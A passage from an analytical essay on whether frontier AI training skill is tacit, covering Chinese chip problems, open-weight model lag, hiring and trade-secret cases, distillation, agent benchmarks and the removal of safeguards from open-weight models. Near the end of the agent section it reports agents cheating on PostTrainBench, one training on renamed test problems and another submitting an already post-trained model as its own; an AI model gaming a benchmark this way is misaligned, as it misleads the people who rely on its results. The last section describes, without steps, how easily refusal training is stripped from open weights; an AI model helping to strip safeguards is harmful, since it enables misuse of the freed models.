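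Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The company ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers, but even with their help on site, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference, the less demanding work of running a finished model, where Huawei's engineers had more success. DeepSeek had hoped to launch R2 in May but had not done so by mid-August.

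The accounts differ on when the pressure began. The Decoder puts it after R1's release in January. SiliconANGLE puts it after the United States blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April, which would have given the team only weeks before the planned launch and little chance to learn unfamiliar machines. The chips may not have been the only cause of delay, since DeepSeek's founder had reportedly told staff that he was disappointed with R2's progress and wanted more time to improve it.

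This pattern of failure in training and success in inference is about what unreliable hardware would produce. Industry sources told the Financial Times that Chinese chips trailed Nvidia's in stability, in the speed of connections between chips, and in software. Such faults hurt training far more than inference, because training ties thousands of chips together for weeks and one bad chip can stop them all, whereas a finished model runs on a few chips and a failed request can be repeated. A lack of tacit skill explains the failure less well than it first appears to. DeepSeek had trained one of the best models in the world a few months before and presumably still had the people, code and data, but it lacked experience with these chips. Huawei's engineers had that experience, yet bringing them in did not solve the problem, as the same remedy had for the Glasgow physicists.

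Yet hardware can only be part of the explanation. In May 2025, while DeepSeek was struggling, Huawei researchers reported that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The chips could evidently support a very large run if the people using them could rewrite the underlying software. Huawei's software probably did not yet contain much of the skill that Nvidia's customers get ready-made. Visiting engineers could not supply all of that skill in the time available. The Argonne team had a milder form of the same problem with Intel chips.

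If so, the barrier should shrink as the software improves. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that success was a matter of time. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that the company said was trained entirely on Huawei hardware. GLM-Image is more useful evidence than Huawei's own models because it comes from a customer, but it is much smaller than a leading language model.

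A shortage of chips also slows learning, because engineers have fewer to practise on. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) agreed that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, but they also blamed a general shortage. They estimated that Huawei would ship about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and fewer in 2026, as it used up its stock of foreign memory. They believed that without export controls DeepSeek would already have had the compute to release R2 and its successor.

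### How far open-weight models trail

A broader measure of catching up is the gap between the best open-weight models and the best hosted ones. It is usually measured as the number of months between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first hosted model to reach the same score. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects several of the group's estimates of this gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies the method to a different index of ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking skills.

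| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability, one model (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 |
| August 2026 | UK institute, via Semafor | Cyber ability | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
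| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 6–7 |

The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably closer to the truth. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite earlier estimates of 6 to 12 months.

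Measuring the lag in months can also make a large difference in scores look small. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matching a hosted model only 3.4 months older. But the best hosted model by then scored 60. Epoch AI likewise equates the four-month lag it found with 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

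Scores and usefulness have not always moved together either. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reply in effect that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open-weight models of mid-2026, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay for. On that view, open models were further behind in 2025 than their scores suggested, and have since improved in ways that the indexes partly miss.

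A lag of four to ten months is not a reliable measure of how long it takes to acquire the missing skill, because other factors also affect it. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have had trouble buying chips, so part of the lag is due to a shortage of compute. Another part is due to secrecy, because the leading companies no longer publish their methods and followers have to rediscover them. Release dates are also an imprecise guide to when a company reached a given capability, because it may test a finished model for months before releasing it, or offer its best model only as a hosted service and publish the weights of another.

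The delay caused by missing skill could even be longer than the lag, because followers save time by training on the leaders' outputs and hiring their staff. A lack of skill might delay a company by ten months while copying saves it six. Companies like Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek have also trained many generations of models, so their lag is a poor guide to how a real beginner would do. The fully open projects are closer to being beginners, and Lambert's rough figure of 18 months is probably a better starting point for them.

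### Failures nobody hears about

All of this evidence is skewed towards successful projects. Marin, Apertus and Olmo describe their failed runs candidly, but in reports on models that eventually worked. Ai2's leaders discussed Olmo's failed early runs on an Interconnects podcast after Olmo 2 was out. The Huawei failure is public only because people talked to reporters about a famous company, and a lesser-known firm could have wasted the same money without the public finding out.

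Unreported failures would best support the tacit-skill view. Suppose that ten well-funded groups with no experience each tried to train a good model, and two succeeded. The public record would show only two newcomers who had managed it with small teams and free software. Readers would conclude that anyone could do it, even though most of the groups that tried could not. Nobody knows what proportion of such groups actually succeed.

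A fairer count would start from a list of entrants made before the results were known. The Korean programme comes close, because the ministry named its five teams in advance. All five delivered a model, but the ministry had picked them from a larger field of applicants and most had built language models before, so their success is weak evidence about what novices can do. Marin also helps by announcing each run before it starts, since any failure would be public. A few dozen projects that announced their runs in advance and recorded their budgets and their staff's experience would be better evidence of the value of skill than more success stories.

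## Staff moves, trade secrets and training on a rival's outputs

Weapons scientists and laser builders passed on much of their skill in person. If people learn frontier training the same way, a company with plenty of chips and money but poor results should improve after hiring people from more successful developers, a strategy Meta tried in 2025.

### Meta's new laboratory

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many users. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta AI executive at the time publicly denied claims that the company had trained its models on test questions. A lack of chips does not explain this disappointment. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about a hundred times as many as Ai2 later used for Olmo 3. Meta also had experience, having already trained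 OPT-175B and three generations of Llama.

In June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new unit whose job, according to The Next Web (2026), was to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang's company, Scale AI, supplies training data to developers, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of it. Wang was not known for training frontier models, but Meta also hired researchers who had done so at OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the unit's chief scientist.

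The new team replaced the training software, model design and data preparation system. After nine months, in April 2026, it released its first model, Muse Spark. According to the programmers' news site daily.dev, Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 42.5, compared with about 76 for those models.

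Meta released an improved version in July and a larger model, Muse Wonder Full, in October. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that the larger model scored 56 on the index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. About sixteen months after announcing the new unit, Meta had gone from a disappointing model to near the top of one widely used index.

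This is what one would expect if success follows people, but Meta changed several other things at the same time.

The best sign of skill is a claim of efficiency, which a company cannot get just by buying more chips. Meta said that its new methods matched Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. But methods improve across the industry, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. In the year between Maverick and Muse Spark, that trend alone would have reduced the compute by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. The remaining factor of about 3.5 could be due to the new staff, though some of it may be due to Maverick's weakness, if the reports of faults in its training are right.

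Compute explains part of the later improvement. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company trained the October models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with a late version of Muse Spark on tasks that its post-training had targeted and tasks it had not. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than Muse Spark's results would predict. Meta credits this to larger and stronger pretrained models, which take more compute to make.

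Reorganisation is a third possibility. Bad management explains much of the poor record of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a laboratory with a clear goal and the chief executive's attention might have done better even with Meta's existing staff. But the change was not smooth. Fortune reports that some staff felt whiplashed by it, and that many people saw a second AI unit as Zuckerberg hedging his bets.

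In 2024 Meta had chips, money and experienced staff but still produced a poor model. It produced a good one after bringing in people from its rivals, though I would not read the case as proof.

It is less clear whether the recruits brought tacit skill or simply knew which methods had worked at OpenAI and Google. Even with their help, Meta needed nine months to reach fourth place.

### DeepSeek's staff

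DeepSeek is a counterexample, because it built R1 with few people from leading American developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from overseas. He described the team as mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university.

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution. The second figure probably overstates how many had seen frontier training up close, since time at an American university doesn't provide the same experience as working at OpenAI. But a list of employers and universities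 leaves out conversations at conferences and calls to former classmates, which mattered a great deal to the British laser builders.

These findings count against the idea that a newcomer must hire from the current leaders. They do not show that a newcomer can succeed without experienced people, because China had its own, both at DeepSeek's parent company and in the teams behind earlier Chinese models. DeepSeek's staff also gained practice by building successively larger models, releasing one with 67 billion parameters in late 2023, one with 236 billion in May 2024 and one with 671 billion that December.

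The skill may therefore be tacit and still quick to acquire if talented people have enough chips to learn on. Researchers would learn more about DeepSeek from a map of who taught whom, like the one Collins drew for lasers, than from its employees' CVs.

### The documents Linwei Ding took

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing documents about the machines Google uses to train its models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, covering the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Ding copied the pages while he was in talks with one Chinese startup and preparing to found another.

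In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out seven convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. Seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

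Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The documents are a clear example of undisclosed knowledge. Google had restricted access to them, and the jury accepted that at least some of their contents were valuable because they were secret. Some of the know-how behind frontier training is therefore written down, and a thief can copy it.

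A defence expert at Ding's trial found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents at issue, according to The Wire China. This opinion supported the defence's argument that the documents had little value, and nobody tested it. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, or had opened them after uploading them to his personal account.

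When a business partner asked Ding whether confidentiality rules covered Google's internal library, he replied that they covered the documents but not a former employee's knowledge. He mainly promoted his own experience when pitching to investors. On one slide, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips.

A recruiter told him that one Chinese company had turned him down because he lacked experience in GPU research. Another company worried that Google's internal systems were so mature, and so specific to the company, that people who had worked with them might not adapt well elsewhere. This limits what a hire can bring, because an engineer can do excellent work using software that hundreds of colleagues built and still leave without knowing how to rebuild it.

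### The people xAI lost to OpenAI

xAI's complaint against OpenAI was about recruitment. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI itself the next month. The suit concerned eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and it accused two of them of stealing source code, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*.

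Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and an amended version on 15 June, this time without letting xAI try again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that a different ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work". Li gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI failed to show he revealed secrets in it. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

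The court never had to decide whether OpenAI had used anything that xAI's former staff knew. In its commentary *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects that question to be one of the hardest in such cases, because a finished model does not show which methods were used to make it.

Judging only by trade-secret lawsuits would also overstate how much of the know-how that moves between companies is written down. An employer can sue over a file or a piece of code, but not over the general judgement an engineer acquired on the job. Thefts of documents therefore end up in court records, while transfers of tacit skill are legal and leave hardly any trace.

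### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation lets a company learn from a rival without taking its files or hiring its staff. Developers' terms of service usually forbid it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI complained to the US Congress about DeepSeek that month. The White House has since accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with American developers, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

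DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge. During peer review of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its pretraining text came from the web, which contains many pages written by AI. Others responded to Anthropic's accusation by pointing out that American developers had trained on books and websites without their owners' permission. That may be a fair complaint about double standards, but it is irrelevant to how much the Chinese companies gained.

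Anthropic's figures suggest the gain varied between companies. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models. Unless those exchanges were unusually valuable, they can explain only a little of DeepSeek's success. Anthropic attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, enough to matter a good deal if most were usable.

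Distillation works best as a substitute for part of post-training. A follower can train on the answers of a leader's model and get much of its reasoning behaviour without repeating the research that produced it, as the developers of Light-R1 and Olmo 3 did.

A follower still needs a good pretrained model to start from. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the results about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the models had mostly picked up its style and had gained little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. The researchers concluded that improving the underlying model would help more than collecting further answers. Later teams got much more out of distillation, partly because they had stronger open-weight models to build on.

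Training on a rival's outputs, known as distillation, doesn't teach a company how to keep thousands of chips working together or find a silent bug in a month-long run. A company that pretrains its own large model needs those skills however much it distils afterwards. But distillation makes test scores a poor measure of them, because a company with modest skill can score well by copying a better model. It also depends on access to that model, so a company that relied on it heavily would tend to stay behind the leader and would lose ground if the leader managed to cut off its access.

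### What very high pay buys

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times later reported that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. A company might pay this much for a rare skill that no document can convey, but it could also have several other reasons.

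Pay for AI researchers can rise with spending on chips even if their skill becomes no rarer. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, a researcher who makes that compute 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year to it, even if another good engineer could learn to do the same within two years. A company may also pay more to hire someone who already has the skill, rather than wait for its own staff to learn, if that lets it sell the best model a few months sooner.

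A recruit from a rival may also know which experiments failed there. Leading developers spend so much on exploration that a list of these failures would save a competitor a great deal of money. The list is undisclosed knowledge, but it could be written down in a memo. This explanation does not fit Deitke's case well, because he made his name at Ai2, which publishes almost everything it does. Meta was presumably paying for his general talent.

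The $14.3 billion that Meta spent on Scale AI is even harder to interpret. It bought nearly half of the company as well as the services of Wang, who ran it, so we can infer very little from the price about what his skills were worth.

Finally, hiring someone takes that person away from a competitor. OpenAI has accused xAI of suing it to discourage staff from joining a rival, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some departing staff in Britain to do no work for up to a year. The payments would have been the same whether Google was waiting for their secrets to go out of date or keeping their skill from a competitor, so they don't reveal its motive.

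## Tests of AI agents on training and reproduction tasks

A company that cannot hire experienced people may be able to use AI agents instead. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write and run programs, search the web and work through many steps without supervision. If agents can train models well, the skill has become fully embedded knowledge, available to anyone who can pay for an agent.

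### Rebuilding papers from their text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce, from scratch, the results of 20 prominent papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents could browse the web but could not look at the original code. The OpenAI researchers then ran each agent's program on a clean machine and scored it against requirements they had drawn up with the papers' authors. Each of the 8,316 requirements concerned whether the code was correct, whether it ran, or whether the results matched the paper.

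The agents received clarifications from the papers' authors along with the text. This gave them some of the knowledge that papers usually leave out, so a low score is better evidence of missing skill than most failed reproductions are.

The best agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored less than 10%. Most of the models stopped well before the 12-hour limit, either claiming to have finished or giving up on a problem. When the researchers removed the option of stopping and changed the instructions, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%. On a version of the test that marked only the written code, o1 scored 43.4%, so it was evidently much better at writing plausible code than at getting it to produce the right results.

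Eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning, or were studying for one, tried to reproduce four of the papers. On three of these, their best attempts scored an average of 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

Even these specialists missed more than half of the requirements, although they had the clarifications and could use AI assistants. They probably missed some because they lacked time. A perfect score may also be out of reach, because Starace and colleagues found that the authors' own code was often incomplete or contained bugs. The models in this comparison are several generations old, so their scores are a baseline for later agents and don't show what agents can do now.

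### Recovering known improvements from hints

A second test varied how much the agents knew. It is based on a public competition to train a small model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors set 21 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns this history into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent receives the program that set one record and tries to match the next.

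The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

F = (t₁ − t) / (t₁ − t₂)

Here t₁ is the time of the record the agent starts from, t₂ is the time of the next record, and t is the agent's time. If the first record is 10 minutes and the next is 8, an agent that reaches 9 minutes scores 50%.

Some agents received no hint. Others received a short plain-language description of the change, a miniature research paper about it, or pseudocode (a readable outline of the program that a computer cannot run). The table gives the results for two models, with ranges covering five ways of organising the agent's search for a solution.

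| Hint | OpenAI's o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 20% | Under 20% |
| Miniature paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Short description | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

With pseudocode hints, o3-mini scored roughly twice as high as with hints in ordinary language, so part of its difficulty was turning a description into a program. But even with the best combination of hints, the agents recovered less than half of the speed-up. They knew what to change and still could not make it work, which suggests that execution was a larger obstacle than missing information.

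Extra explanation did not help the models either. One record depended on a programming tool so new that it may not have been in their training data. When the researchers added an explanation of the tool with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

However, the hints were short and may have left out details that mattered. Zhao and colleagues also did not give them to human engineers, so nobody knows how much of the speed-up a competent person would have recovered from them.

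o3-mini did even worse when it had to build on its own work. In the main test, agents started each task from a human record, so their earlier mistakes did not carry over. In a further experiment, o3-mini had all the hints but had to start each task from its own previous program. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. This experiment is closer to real research because developers of new models also have to build on their own earlier work.

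The agents in this study used models from early 2025. The competition is still useful as a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a version with a limited budget among the five tasks it used to examine Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### Post-training a small model

The best evidence on how quickly agents are improving comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on post-training. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a test on which to improve the model's score, one H100 chip, web access and ten hours. The agent had to find or write training examples, write the training program, run it and hand in a finished model. The researchers repeated this with four pretrained models, including SmolLM3, and seven tests of subjects such as mathematics, programming and medical advice.

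They compared the results with the official versions of the same four models, which their developers had post-trained. The table also includes later results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which used the same tests and time limit.

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
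| Nobody, but with a few worked examples in each request | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best agent in March 2026) | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 (November 2026 paper) | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (November 2026 paper) | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer system (November 2026 paper) | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

Between March and November, the best score rose from less than half of the developers' result to about three quarters of it. A version of *PostTrainBench* for a machine-learning conference gave an intermediate figure of 27.9%. The November comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents may already be closer to the developers' result than the table shows.

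The early gains were easier than they look, because the untrained models often failed by giving their answers in the wrong format. Adding a few worked examples to the request more than doubled their score without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions, but thought that matching the developers would take harder methods, such as distillation from a stronger model or reinforcement learning. By that standard, agents have only recently started on the difficult part.

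The gap also varies by subject. On a test of whether a model can call software tools correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol's models averaged 94%, ahead of the developers' 85%. On competition mathematics, the best agent scored 12% and the developers 29%. On creative writing, the scores were 37% and 70%. The developers also had a harder job, because they were making one model for many tasks, while an agent could train each model for a single test.

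One run by Claude Opus 4.5 shows the kind of judgement that agents lacked. The agent tried to train a model on about 203,000 programming examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours when the limit was 10. The job timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the number of examples to 20,000, fixed a missing file and tried again with 30,000. It finished with a model that solved 37% of the test problems, up from none, and the agent itself cost less than $5 to run. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the running time first, but trying again works well enough when attempts are cheap.

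### Expertise written down for agents

Much of the progress during 2026 came from giving agents better instructions and tools. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, argue that post-training requires an agent to plan its experiments, keep training jobs stable and remember what it has tried over many hours, as well as write code. They built software that uses human experience of training to guide an agent through this work. In the November comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% with this software and 19.0% without it.

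*TrainExplorer* gives GLM-5.2 a library of more than 300 research papers, from which a planning agent chooses methods that suit the task. It also adds a rule that the system may change only one part of the recipe at a time, as the SmolLM3 team did in its ablations. On one of the four pretrained models, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the library and 34.2% without the rule.

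An older model, GLM-4.7, had scored 7.5% in March, the same as with no training. It reached 33.4% with a system called ANDES. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) says ANDES gives the agent a ready-made method for generating training examples and checking what they improve. Some of the gain in score may be distillation, if the large model wrote the examples the small one learned from.

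These results count against the idea that the skill is wholly tacit. People could put the advice that helped into words, and software could then pass it to a model that had previously done badly. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so no company could stop a newcomer from using it this way. These aids helped less with competition mathematics and writing, where the developers are still well ahead.

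### Agents inside the leading companies

The most capable agents are in use at companies that already employ experts. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on models, compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

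METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

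Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described this as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right, some of what its rivals lack can be written down, so it is undisclosed knowledge rather than tacit skill.

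The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that Google was also using AI to generate three quarters of its new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it.

Neither company's experience shows whether agents can replace an engineer's skill or only their labour. An agent that writes in an hour what would take an engineer a day speeds up research even if the engineer made all the important decisions. A team without such an engineer would get the agent's code but not the engineer's decisions. The Google DeepMind figure suggests that this distinction still matters, although a human contribution could be anything from redesigning a change to adding one sentence of guidance.

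### From a ten-hour test to a frontier run

All three benchmarks are tiny compared with the real task. An agent in PostTrainBench gets ten chip-hours, while the main pretraining run of SmolLM3, itself a small model, used about 28,000 times as many. In the speedrunning tasks, the agent sees its result within an hour and can try again immediately. In a frontier run, a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks and cost millions of dollars, so it would be expensive to replace an engineer who recognises the fault with an agent that learns by repeated failure.

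In these tests, the agent is also told exactly what counts as success. The SmolLM3 team had no such help when its model was worse than it should have been even though its loss was falling normally. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that AI may not have improved as quickly at tasks where correct answers are harder to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that better tests are also becoming harder to make.

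These limits could make agents look better or worse than they are. A developer with a large budget can give its agents far more than ten hours and one chip, run many of them at once, and let them use software that already handles machine failures. Agents might then manage a large run before they can match an expert working with a single chip, provided that the run resembles earlier ones.

The most useful experiment for measuring how much agents help newcomers would give the same agents to experienced engineers and to capable programmers who had never trained a large model. If the programmers did nearly as well, the agents would be supplying the missing skill, whereas a wider gap between the groups than without agents would mean that the agents made existing skill more valuable. None of the three benchmarks makes this comparison, and METR's study covers a company staffed by experts.

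Beginners would also have trouble checking what an agent had done. Rank and colleagues used another model to inspect every agent's code and data for cheating, and it flagged 23 violations by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, committed 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied problems from the test, renamed the functions in them, and used them as training data. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one of Alibaba's models, so it submitted the version that Alibaba had already post-trained. The researchers gave cheating runs the untrained model's score, but a beginner who didn't know what to look for would have seen only a good result.

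## Removing safeguards from open-weight models: effort and spread

A beginner who trains a model with an AI agent may not notice that the result is poor. Safeguard removal is easier to check, because the beginner can see whether the altered model answers requests it used to refuse.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Much of a hosted model's protection, such as filters and monitoring, sits outside the model and depends on controlling access to it, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but anyone who downloads them can choose not to run it. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable.

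Safety tuning takes more work to remove because it is part of the weights, but it is shallow compared with pretraining. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, from trillions of tokens of text. Safety tuning comes later, uses far less data, and mainly teaches the model when to refuse. The knowledge behind a refused answer usually stays in the weights, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming.

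Refusal seems to have a fairly simple basis. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused (described in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible with access to the weights".

Some open-weight models have safeguards so weak that they barely need removing. When AISI tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, the models' safeguards hardly interfered. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the next model in the GLM series, which Zhipu released in August. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic published this comparison and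 sells hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but AISI, which has no such interest, had a similar experience with GLM-5.2.

### From specialist work to minutes on a laptop

Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, a company that tests the safety of AI models for their developers, told NPR in May 2026 that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anybody with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now do it. The NPR report, carried by Michigan Public as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, adds that free software has automated the work and may need only a few minutes.

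The Financial Times itself removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 the same month, in tests it ran with Alice. This took less than 10 minutes and no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removal might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor" but had become much easier for the average person.

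Alice sells safety services, so it gains when developers and governments worry about this problem. But the programmer behind one of the free tools, who objects to safeguards on principle, describes the work as just as easy. He told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He has his own reason to boast, but he and Alice are on opposite sides of the argument over safeguards, and they would be unlikely to agree on the effort involved if it were much greater than they say.

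Removing safeguards became cheap before it stopped requiring much skill. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, mentions a research team that by 2024 had removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Those researchers were experts, but over the next two years programmers built the necessary decisions into software, so users no longer had to make them.

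Ten minutes is probably less than a complete beginner would need. It covers running the software, but not finding and installing it, downloading the weights or dealing with error messages. The journalists were also working with a security company. A fairer test would be to give the task to a few dozen people with no background in AI and record how many succeeded within a day. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the claim that anyone can do it rests on demonstrations and expert opinion. Even a weekend, though, would be far less than the years that weapons designers needed to train a recruit.

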